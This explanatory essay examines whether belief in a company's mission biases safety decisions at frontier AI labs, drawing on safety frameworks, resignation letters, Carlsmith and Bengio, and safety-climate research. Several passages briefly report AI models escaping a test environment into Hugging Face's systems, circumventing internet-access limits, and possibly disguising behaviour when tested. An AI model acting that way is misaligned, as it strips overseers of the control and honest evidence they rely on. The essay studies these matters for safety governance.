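# Mission, Enthusiasm and Safety Judgment in AI Companies

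## Who judges safety at an AI company, and where bias can enter

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Several times in the life of a model, a lab has to make a safety judgment, deciding how dangerous the model is and whether staff may continue training it, use it inside the company or release it to the public. Governments have begun to regulate how labs make these judgments, but the people who make them are still mostly the labs' own employees and executives.

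Many of the people who judge safety at an AI company believe that the company's success is good for the world. Mission commitment is this sincere belief among staff. Public advocacy means arguing in public for a company, its strategy or its technology, through essays, interviews, lobbying or recruiting. Either can occur without the other, as with a committed engineer who never gives an interview or a hired lobbyist who doesn't care about the company's mission, but chief executives usually have both. People disagree about whether either one biases safety judgments, and how much compared with money and competition.

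### From test to release

A company sets out the rules for these judgments in a frontier safety framework, a published account of which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what must happen when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the idea. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for release and some form of accountability, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds. The maximum fine is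 $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Staff begin by testing the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, where it creates an unprecedented one. For instance, a model counts as High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can safely test that from start to finish, so evaluators rely on proxies such as scores on related tasks, and experts then probe the model by hand. A model may fail a task under one prompt but manage it with better tools, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability,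 a process they call elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, staff treat the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The people who run these tests mostly work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI says that it "may" bring in outside evaluators, which leaves the choice with OpenAI. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different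 senior people are responsible for different risks.

Next, staff compare the results with the thresholds, which involves judgment. At OpenAI, the finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects both the scores and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, instead of relying on those assessments alone.

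The findings then go into a written report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards of a single model, usually when they launch it. A system card therefore serves the launch as well as the safety process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out on release day, September 3, and introduces Astra as the company's most capable widely available model. Five of its seven main points describe improvements or added protections. But it also discloses that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the previous model's.

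At Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders make the final safety decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject experts on the staff draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The chief executive also raises money, is responsible for revenue and is the company's most visible advocate. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group, described by the company as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders", recommends approval, further tests or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice.

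The board comes last. After approving a report, Anthropic's executives inform the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees who elect part of the board. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar or greater risks, both the board and the trust must approve it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The first version, in 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI named several heads of its technical teams alongside the directors. Later that year it became a committee of directors without Altman. Its members neither build nor sell the models, but they depend for much of their information on people who do, since company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

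At both companies, then, people with a stake in the model produce the evidence, write it up and make the decision, while most of the others involved join at the end. These judgments also start well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stages running from research in sealed test environments, through use inside the company, to public release, and staff can misjudge a model at any of them.

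### Estimate, threshold and search

A safety judgment can go wrong in the estimate of the risk, the amount of risk the company accepts, or the search for evidence.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its staff put the harm of the catastrophe at 1,000 units and the benefit of the release at 1. Release is acceptable only if the expected harm, the probability of the catastrophe times 1,000, is less than 1, so the probability must be below 0.1%. But the evidence supports a probability of 0.3%. The expected harm is then 3, and the company should hold the model back.

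Staff may lower the risk estimate by explaining away a little of each alarming result. If the estimate falls to 0.08%, expected harm falls to 0.8 and the release passes. They may instead leave the estimate at 0.3% and raise the benefit. If someone points out that a worse rival would otherwise lead the field, and the group agrees to value the release at 4, the threshold rises to 0.4%, so the release passes. Or the company may never run the revealing test. If the earlier evidence supports only 0.05%, and an alarming result is six times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, that result would multiply the odds of danger by six and bring the estimate to 0.3%. Without the test, everyone works from 0.05% in good faith and the release goes ahead.

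A team with a launch date may well skip that test because it thinks only of the cases where the result would be reassuring. If dangerous models give the alarming result 90% of the time and safe ones 15%, the team can expect reassurance in about 85 cases out of 100, and in those cases the test only takes time. In the other 15, it prevents a release with a net expected loss of 2 units. Averaged over all 100 cases, the test is worth about 0.3 units, or nearly a third of the value of the release itself.

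Bias can enter without anyone lying. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An evaluator who hopes for a launch might accept a reassuring result at once but ask for three repeats of an alarming one. Each request could be sensible, but the evaluator has not given the reassuring result the same scrutiny.

It is hard to prove that someone has shaded the estimate. The gap between 0.3% and 0.08% is less than a factor of four, and competent people with no wish to please could differ by that much about a kind of disaster that has never happened. The known errors of judgment also don't all have to favor release. OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. With Astra, the company's estimate moved against its short-term commercial interest.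 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical and said that the company had temporarily slowed its work. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. This is only one case, and OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, but it does not fit the idea that staff always understate the risk.

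Companies tend to move the threshold more openly, because they can defend the change as policy. Most frameworks give readers little basis for holding a company to its threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve below 25% on how well they define the risk a company will tolerate. OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. In the framework it wrote for regulators, the term includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its own Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There is a reason for having both, since the lower figures follow the law, but the difference shows how much a judgment of severe harm depends on the chosen threshold.

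Anthropic makes an argument in its policy similar to the invented one about a worse rival. It warns that if careful developers paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When the company relies on a comparison with rivals, it must analyse the benefits of continuing in its Risk Report, including "considerations related to our mission". Commitment to the mission therefore formally counts among the benefits. This may be right if the company really is safer than its rivals, but the people who weigh that benefit are also those most inclined to believe in it. Requiring approval from the board and the trust seems a sensible response to that problem.

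Failures to look for risks leave the least evidence, because a report can be accurate about every test that staff ran and still omit what they didn't test. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The low estimate thus kept the company from collecting evidence that could have corrected it. Closer monitoring also requires someone to approve the expense, since the new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. Nothing in Pachocki's account suggests that wishful thinking caused the low estimate, and an honest mistake would have had the same result.

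Anthropic found a smaller gap when it reviewed its first year under its policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities, and it began tracking such gaps. It now promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain a commitment to full elicitation.

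Much of the search for problems falls outside written rules, so it matters what safety culture a company has, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats danger in daily work. A framework can require staff to run a test, but it can't control whether a tester who finds something odd the evening before a launch expects thanks or irritation. That expectation may determine whether the tester reports it.

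### When people simply value things differently

People can disagree about values without being biased. Two directors can both accept the 0.3% figure and still vote differently because one values the benefit of the release at 1 and the other at 4. Perhaps the director who says 4 cares more about patients whom faster medical research would save. Neither has misread the evidence, and further tests of the model would not resolve their disagreement.

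Bias enters when someone chooses the value assigned to a benefit to get a particular answer. Timing can be evidence of this. If the value was 1 until the test came back and rose to 4 the week after, the test result probably influenced the change. Another check is to ask whether the director would accept the same argument from a competitor. This risk of bias is a large part of the reason to write thresholds down in advance. A company that published a threshold of 0.1% in January may have good reasons for using 0.4% in June, but it will have to explain them.

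The argument about the rival mixes value judgments with factual predictions. Suppose the extra 3 units of benefit come from a 30% chance that the rival takes the lead if the company waits, multiplied by the 10 units that would be lost if that happened. How bad a given outcome would be depends partly on values, but the 30% is a forecast, and so is the belief that the rival would behave worse. Motivated reasoning can distort both forecasts as easily as it distorts the estimate of catastrophe, and they are rarely tested in the same way.

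There are three competing accounts of how belief in a company's mission affects safety judgment in practice. According to the first, belief distorts judgment, because committed people find reasons to think their own project is safe and needed. According to the second, belief protects safety, because people who took the job out of concern about the danger will look for it and accept delays that others would not. According to the third, incentives determine the outcome, and money and competition would push any staff towards much the same releases, whether or not they believe in the mission.

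## The case that commitment to a mission distorts safety judgment

Three people who left frontier labs in 2026 have publicly argued that their former employers misjudge danger. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, accused both companies of recklessness. In October, David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, blamed the company's working habits and its lack of people with experience in hazardous industries. In November, Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) addressed mission commitment more directly than the other two had, arguing that belief in Anthropic had made its staff willing to accept more risk.

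### Zarkesh on guarding the lead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. His argument depends on his former colleagues being sincere. He thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world.

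Zarkesh's argument begins with what he sees as the premise on which Anthropic was founded, that the world would be better off if the people building very powerful AI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic fits that description has an altruistic reason to want it ahead of OpenAI and Google. Staying ahead becomes a moral duty, a belief Zarkesh calls competitive altruism. A decision that might lose Anthropic its lead then looks bad for the world as well as for the company, so it needs an exceptional reason. Zarkesh says he was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for such decisions.

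People who reason this way can read every test result correctly and still release too much, because fear of a worse rival makes them accept more risk without changing their estimate of it.

Zarkesh sees this in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later it came to welcome faster progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He adds that competitive pressure weakened its safety policies, citing the end of its promise to pause on its own under certain conditions. Anthropic also decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it keeps none of a business customer's data, but then reversed that decision. Zarkesh accepts that these were difficult decisions and that a leading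 company can influence the rest of the industry. But all the changes he lists made it easier for Anthropic to keep up with competitors.

If Anthropic pushes ahead because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, thinking better of its competitors would weaken its reason to do so. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about them, especially about OpenAI and Sam Altman. He thinks "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and of China have already hampered cooperation. He also thinks Anthropic has sped up the race, both by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

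The same incentive affects individuals. People who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. If they come to think better of their rivals, they also have to think worse of their own work. Colleagues who share their biases are unlikely to point them out. Zarkesh began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but says he saw the full extent of his motivated reasoning only after leaving.

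Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. More recently, the company has let outside evaluators work inside it, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These three steps matter for his argument because each probably reduces Anthropic's lead. The bar he describes may be high, but the company has cleared it several times, and he offers no measure of how high it is.

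His change of mind is also hard to interpret. After resigning, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Those conversations may have corrected biases he picked up at Anthropic or given him new ones. Having given up his job, he also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. The letter is good evidence that people at Anthropic reason this way, particularly since others describe the same thinking, but it is much weaker evidence of how many decisions would have gone differently without that reasoning.

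### Robinson on trial and error

In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*, Robinson criticizes how OpenAI's staff work more than what they believe. He helped build the process he criticizes. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

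OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Robinson argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Hypothetically, if each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company would have a 46% chance of at least one over 12 launches. That may be tolerable while the company can repair the damage and apply what it learns, which it can't do if the failure is irreversible.

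Robinson thinks that point is close. He quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real near-term risk of an irreversible loss of control. A Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), also reports that Robinson attributes the habit to the culture of Silicon Valley, which owes its success to extreme confidence and lacks the humility that dangerous technology calls for.

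People whose company has succeeded by releasing products early and fixing them later have good grounds to trust the method, and every launch that passes without disaster seems to confirm it. They can honestly come to trust it too much. Robinson describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but says that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). A rushed team can still run all its standard tests, but it is more likely to miss a problem that nobody thought to test for.

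Robinson also says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or controlling risk in financial systems. He wants labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports. *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying they need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. In one of his examples, a model in training got around its limits on internet access after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI had already tightened its controls. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, which it was supposed to do. He thinks new rules and laws would not be enough, because the fault lies in the culture.

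There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, since early releases can expose problems that no internal test would find, while the harm is still small. That case weakens as the possible harm grows. Robinson's own remedy is also limited, because safety experts from other industries could teach a lab how to plan, check and stop, but couldn't supply the science that Robinson wants before anyone builds much stronger models. Engineers at a nuclear plant understand the physics of a reactor, whereas Robinson says that AI researchers don't yet have a full definition of alignment and that models may notice when someone is testing them and disguise their behavior.

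In reply, OpenAI said that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Constantin, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Some recent evidence supported OpenAI's reply. That same week it had called off the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, and it had stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

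These decisions show that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but they don't rebut Robinson's point about expertise. Improving the monitoring after it has failed is itself an example of the trial and error he objects to.

Some readers questioned his motives. 凤凰网 collected comments suggesting that people in AI raise moral objections only after they have made their money, and one reader wanted everyone who resigns on moral grounds to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be useful but wouldn't settle much, because a former employee who still holds shares may lose money by criticizing the company. Another commenter pointed out that a person who can afford to speak may still be telling the truth.

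### Coxon on the gamble

Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in his resignation statement, which appears in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He says many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He says staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well, but think they must build the technology themselves, despite the risk, because nobody else will act responsibly.

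Zarkesh described this reasoning in his letter more than two months later. He thinks Anthropic could do a great deal of good if it questioned some of its beliefs. Coxon goes further, objecting to any private company taking this gamble on everyone's behalf, however well it understands the danger. He argues that a company would need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available, and he believes there are better ones. In his view, the Hugging Face incident had made it more viable for American labs to agree to slow down, and preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

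Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account, Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

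This testimony fits poorly with a simple version of the case, in which believers play down the danger. People who publicly put the risk of extinction above 10% are not playing it down, although they could still be too hopeful about the model they are about to release. The testimony fits Zarkesh's version better, in which commitment changes how much risk people will accept. But Marks also names commercial pressure, and he doesn't separate its effect from that of commitment.

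### When "better us than them" is sound

The logic of "better us than them" is sound in itself. If someone is going to build a dangerous technology regardless, a careful builder is preferable to a careless one. Whether a company should therefore try to lead the field depends on several quantities that are easy to misjudge.

Suppose a company believes that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if it leads and 20% if a rival does. It has a 20% chance of leading if it holds back and a 50% chance if it pushes. Holding back gives an overall risk of 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 20%, or 19%. Pushing gives 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 20%, or 17.5%. Pushing therefore lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, as long as nothing else changes. The table shows how the result differs when other things do change.

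| Assumption | Risk if the company holds back | Risk if it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 19% | 17.5% |
| Pushing speeds up the race and adds 2 points of risk, whoever leads | 19% | 19.5% |
| The company weakens its own safeguards to keep up, so its risk rises from 15% to 18% | 19% | 19% |
| The company puts the rival's risk at 40% instead of 20% | 35% | 27.5% |

More generally, pushing helps only if the risk it adds is smaller than the gain in the chance of leading multiplied by the difference in risk between the rival and the company. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has added a lot of risk, which would put it in the second row. The third row shows the problem with giving up safeguards to protect a lead. The lead was worth having only because the company was safer than its rival, and a three-point rise in its own risk is enough to cancel the benefit.

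In the last row, the benefit of pushing rises to 7.5 points, five times what it was, only because the company's opinion of its rival has changed. The company could use a benefit that large to excuse far more acceleration or far weaker safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check that opinion, and the people who hold it have strong reasons to keep it.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an agreement. Suppose a deal to slow down would cut the risk to 10% no matter who leads, and pushing ahead would ruin the chance of getting one. Holding back and negotiating is then better if the chance of a deal is more than about one in six. A person who distrusts the other side could easily put it lower. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company at the front has more influence over any deal, so pushing ahead may make one more likely. There is some support for this, since Amodei called for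 the industry to slow down and Altman backed the idea. The most important disagreement here is probably whether a lead wins cooperation or provokes rivals to race harder, which the example can't settle.

### What could change a believer's mind

People at an AI company who have a low opinion of its competitors can interpret almost any news to fit that opinion. They can take a rival's accident as proof of carelessness and its responsible acts as a possible attempt to get good publicity. If their own company has an accident, they can assume the rival would have had a worse one, and if it drops a safeguard, they can blame the rival's irresponsibility for forcing the decision.

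A rival's behavior can be hard to read because the same act may fit both goodwill and self-interest. Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Labs usually guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast a company is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a true olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, but admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a system of limits based on this measure.

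Statements are even easier to dismiss, because they take little effort to write. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yet people at Anthropic would probably take the same words from one of their own leaders as a sign of responsibility.

The problem will be worse in any negotiation over pacing. Every proposed mechanism has flaws. Perplexity loss, for instance, is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because later training and safety filters also matter. A company will therefore always have a credible objection to a rule that puts it at a disadvantage. Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could tell which of its objections come from its competitive interests.

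Employees who believe their own lab is the most responsible can make that belief testable by writing down in advance what would count against it. Someone at Anthropic might have predicted in January that OpenAI would never call off a launch because of a failed safety test, and would have had to admit a mistake in the autumn. If the staff of three labs each think their own is the most responsible, at least two of the groups are wrong. Those two probably feel as sure as the third, so a group's confidence is weak evidence that it is right.

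People who have worked at more than one lab can compare them directly, though they are few and have their own reasons for moving. Coxon's testimony partly supports Anthropic's view of itself, since he found that people there understood the danger better. But he didn't think this made the company act responsibly, and better understanding doesn't make a company a safer leader than its rival unless it changes what the company does.

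Zarkesh's account should have to pass the same kind of test. If Anthropic resists a proposal to slow down, that seems to confirm it, and if Anthropic makes a sacrifice, he can credit the company and still say that the bar is too high. A clearer test would be a pacing rule that Anthropic expected to help OpenAI more than itself, and if Anthropic accepted the rule, that would be strong evidence against him.

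## Two rival accounts: belief protects safety, or competition decides

Zarkesh and Coxon think Anthropic's staff take more risk because they believe in the company. Anthropic's supporters agree that the staff believe in it, but think this makes the company safer. Other insiders think competition matters more than belief.

### The argument for a safety-minded lab

The case for founding a lab like Anthropic assumes that other companies will build very powerful AI whatever anyone else does. A lab that takes the danger seriously can do things that outsiders can't. Its researchers can study the most capable models, which may have flaws that smaller ones lack. It can develop cheap safety measures for rivals to copy, and governments may listen to its warnings because it builds the technology. It has to stay near the front to do any of this, so it also needs customers and investors.

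Defenders of this strategy doubt that stopping would help. Some rivals don't believe in the danger and would be glad to see a competitor drop out, partly because engineers who want to work at the frontier would have fewer places to go.

Other companies have published frontier safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own, which is some evidence that rivals copy its safety practices. But a framework costs little to write. The evidence would be stronger if a rival had adopted an expensive safeguard because Anthropic had shown that it worked.

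Supporters also argue that people who took a job because they feared the technology have a reason to look for bad news, and can threaten to leave if the company ignores it. A lab that depends on scarce researchers has to take that threat seriously, provided the researchers really would leave.

### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was taking a job helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

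He thinks that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as testing powerful models for alarming behavior, publishing what they find and supporting regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and guesses that the benefit outweighs the company's contribution to the race. The industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which makes it much harder. He also thinks that he could do good there even if the company as a whole did harm.

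His doubts take up at least as much of the essay as his reasons. He thinks the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future is at least 10%, and that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, so for him the only good reason to build it is that someone else otherwise will. He would support a global agreement to stop anyone from building it until the science is much better.

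The most important doubt about whether commitment protects safety is Carlsmith's. He is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. If he is right to worry, commitment may protect safety only while doing so costs the company fairly little.

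Carlsmith also took precautions against his own bias. He had already published his main views on AI, so he and others can compare his later views with them. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely on most subjects and would need its approval only to write about his work there. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose value. But he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but if his views do change, it will be hard to tell whether he learned something or just drifted toward the views around him.

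Some readers were unconvinced. One thought the essay read like a full justification for turning the job down. Another asked when it would be right for Anthropic to leave the race, which Carlsmith hadn't specified. He has made it unusually easy for others to check whether his opinions change, but he has given them less information for judging whether the company has acted unacceptably.

The essay shows that a person can join a lab without playing down the danger. But Carlsmith wrote it before his first day, so it can't tell us how he judges risk once he has colleagues, a project and a launch date.

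### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave frontier lab staff the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

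Bengio rejects the claim that a responsible company, or the United States, must build this technology first. He thinks no company is prepared to build it safely, and neither is the United States or its rival, in which case it matters less who leads. He had briefed the UN Security Council the week before, and noticed that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very like his own. He concludes from their companies' actions that the two men don't really believe they have a choice.

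Carlsmith agrees with much of this, including the need for restraint and the lack of a plan. He and Bengio differ mainly on what one more worried employee can achieve. Leaving may make a lab slightly more dangerous if it would quickly replace that person with someone less worried, but staying may do more harm if the person's work mostly helps the lab ship models or look more trustworthy than it is. Which choice is better probably depends on whether the person speeds up training or runs dangerous-capability tests, a distinction Bengio doesn't make in his general appeal.

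Bengio also founded a place where they could work instead, a nonprofit called LawZero that is trying to build AI that will respect human safety instructions. He says that the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, but it needs staff, so Bengio has an interest in people following his advice. Carlsmith, on the other side, also worries about the concentration of talent. He concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that this could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company.

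Bengio's admission that he played down colleagues' warnings for years may be the most useful part of his letter for judging the three accounts. He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he describes this as motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He was a university researcher, so a frontier lab's share price can't easily explain it. He changed his mind after ChatGPT convinced him that the technology was much further along than he had assumed, and he didn't have to leave an employer first.

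### What reliable organizations do

Bengio's experience suggests that devotion to the work can blind people. Yet some organizations with devoted staff run dangerous technology and have very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and her colleagues at Berkeley began studying several of these high-reliability organizations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants.

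On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, planes take off and land within a few yards of people, fuel and weapons. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, traced the crew's safety record to how its members pay attention to one another. Each sailor keeps in mind how the jobs fit together and puts the whole operation ahead of his or her own task. Good equipment helps, but Weick and Roberts regard reliability as something people achieve together and can lose if they stop paying attention.

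Weick's 1987 paper *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* explains why a shared culture might help. A complex technology can fail in more ways than any one person can imagine, so an organization needs people who know different things, talk to each other and can act on the spot. It can safely give them that freedom if they share priorities, because they will then make compatible decisions without waiting for orders.

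Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, described the daily habits involved. People in these organizations treat small failures as clues to bigger ones and distrust simple explanations. They watch the work itself closely, prepare to recover from surprises and let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank. In a well-known story from this research, a sailor lost a tool on a carrier's deck and reported it. A jet engine could have sucked it in, so the ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day the officers publicly commended the sailor.

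A strong shared purpose can evidently exist alongside great vigilance, but it is harder to show that the purpose produces the vigilance. The Berkeley group picked organizations that already had good safety records. Without a comparison group of accident-prone organizations, nobody can say whether those had less sense of purpose. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that, however good the culture, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave no time to intervene.

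Weick's argument also gives labs a reason to worry about hiring people who think alike. Shared priorities help staff to coordinate, but staff who also share assumptions are likely to miss the same things. Anthropic's staff may share priorities without having enough variety in knowledge to avoid this problem, and Robinson complained of a similar gap in expertise at OpenAI.

### Safety climate and accidents

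Ordinary workplaces provide more data. Psychologists measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices, and compare it with the number of injuries. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of steelworkers, coal miners, nurses, hairstylists and other workers. Of the factors they compared, the safety climate of a whole group was most strongly associated with accidents and injuries.

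Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) report in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that an earlier meta-analysis (Clarke, 2006) found a correlation of −0.33 between safety climate and injuries when researchers measured climate first and counted injuries afterwards. The correlation was −0.22 when they counted past injuries. Neither is large. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.33 would mean that about 61% of workplaces with an above-average climate had fewer injuries than average, compared with 39% of the rest. For −0.22, the figures would be 57% and 43%.

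Part of the link arises because people think less of their employer's safety after a colleague gets hurt. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. This differs from Clarke's pattern, perhaps because Clarke combined studies of individuals with studies of groups. Beus and colleagues also found that some questionnaires exaggerated the link by including questions that weren't about climate, and that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods.

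Underreporting may make the link between safety climate and injuries look weaker than it is. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a reward. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research linking a poor climate to more underreporting, so the workplaces with the worst climates may look safer than they are.

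More recent studies leave the cause open. A 2025 study of hospitals, *Enhancing hospital safety*, found a path coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance, meaning that a one-standard-deviation rise in climate went with a 0.62-standard-deviation rise in performance, after allowing for the other factors in the model. But the researchers warn that existing methods haven't yet established that climate causes better performance. The study of job stress found that climate affected accident risk only indirectly, through stress. If that applies to AI companies, a lab could have sincere leaders and good policies and still lose much of the safety benefit by rushing from one launch to the next.

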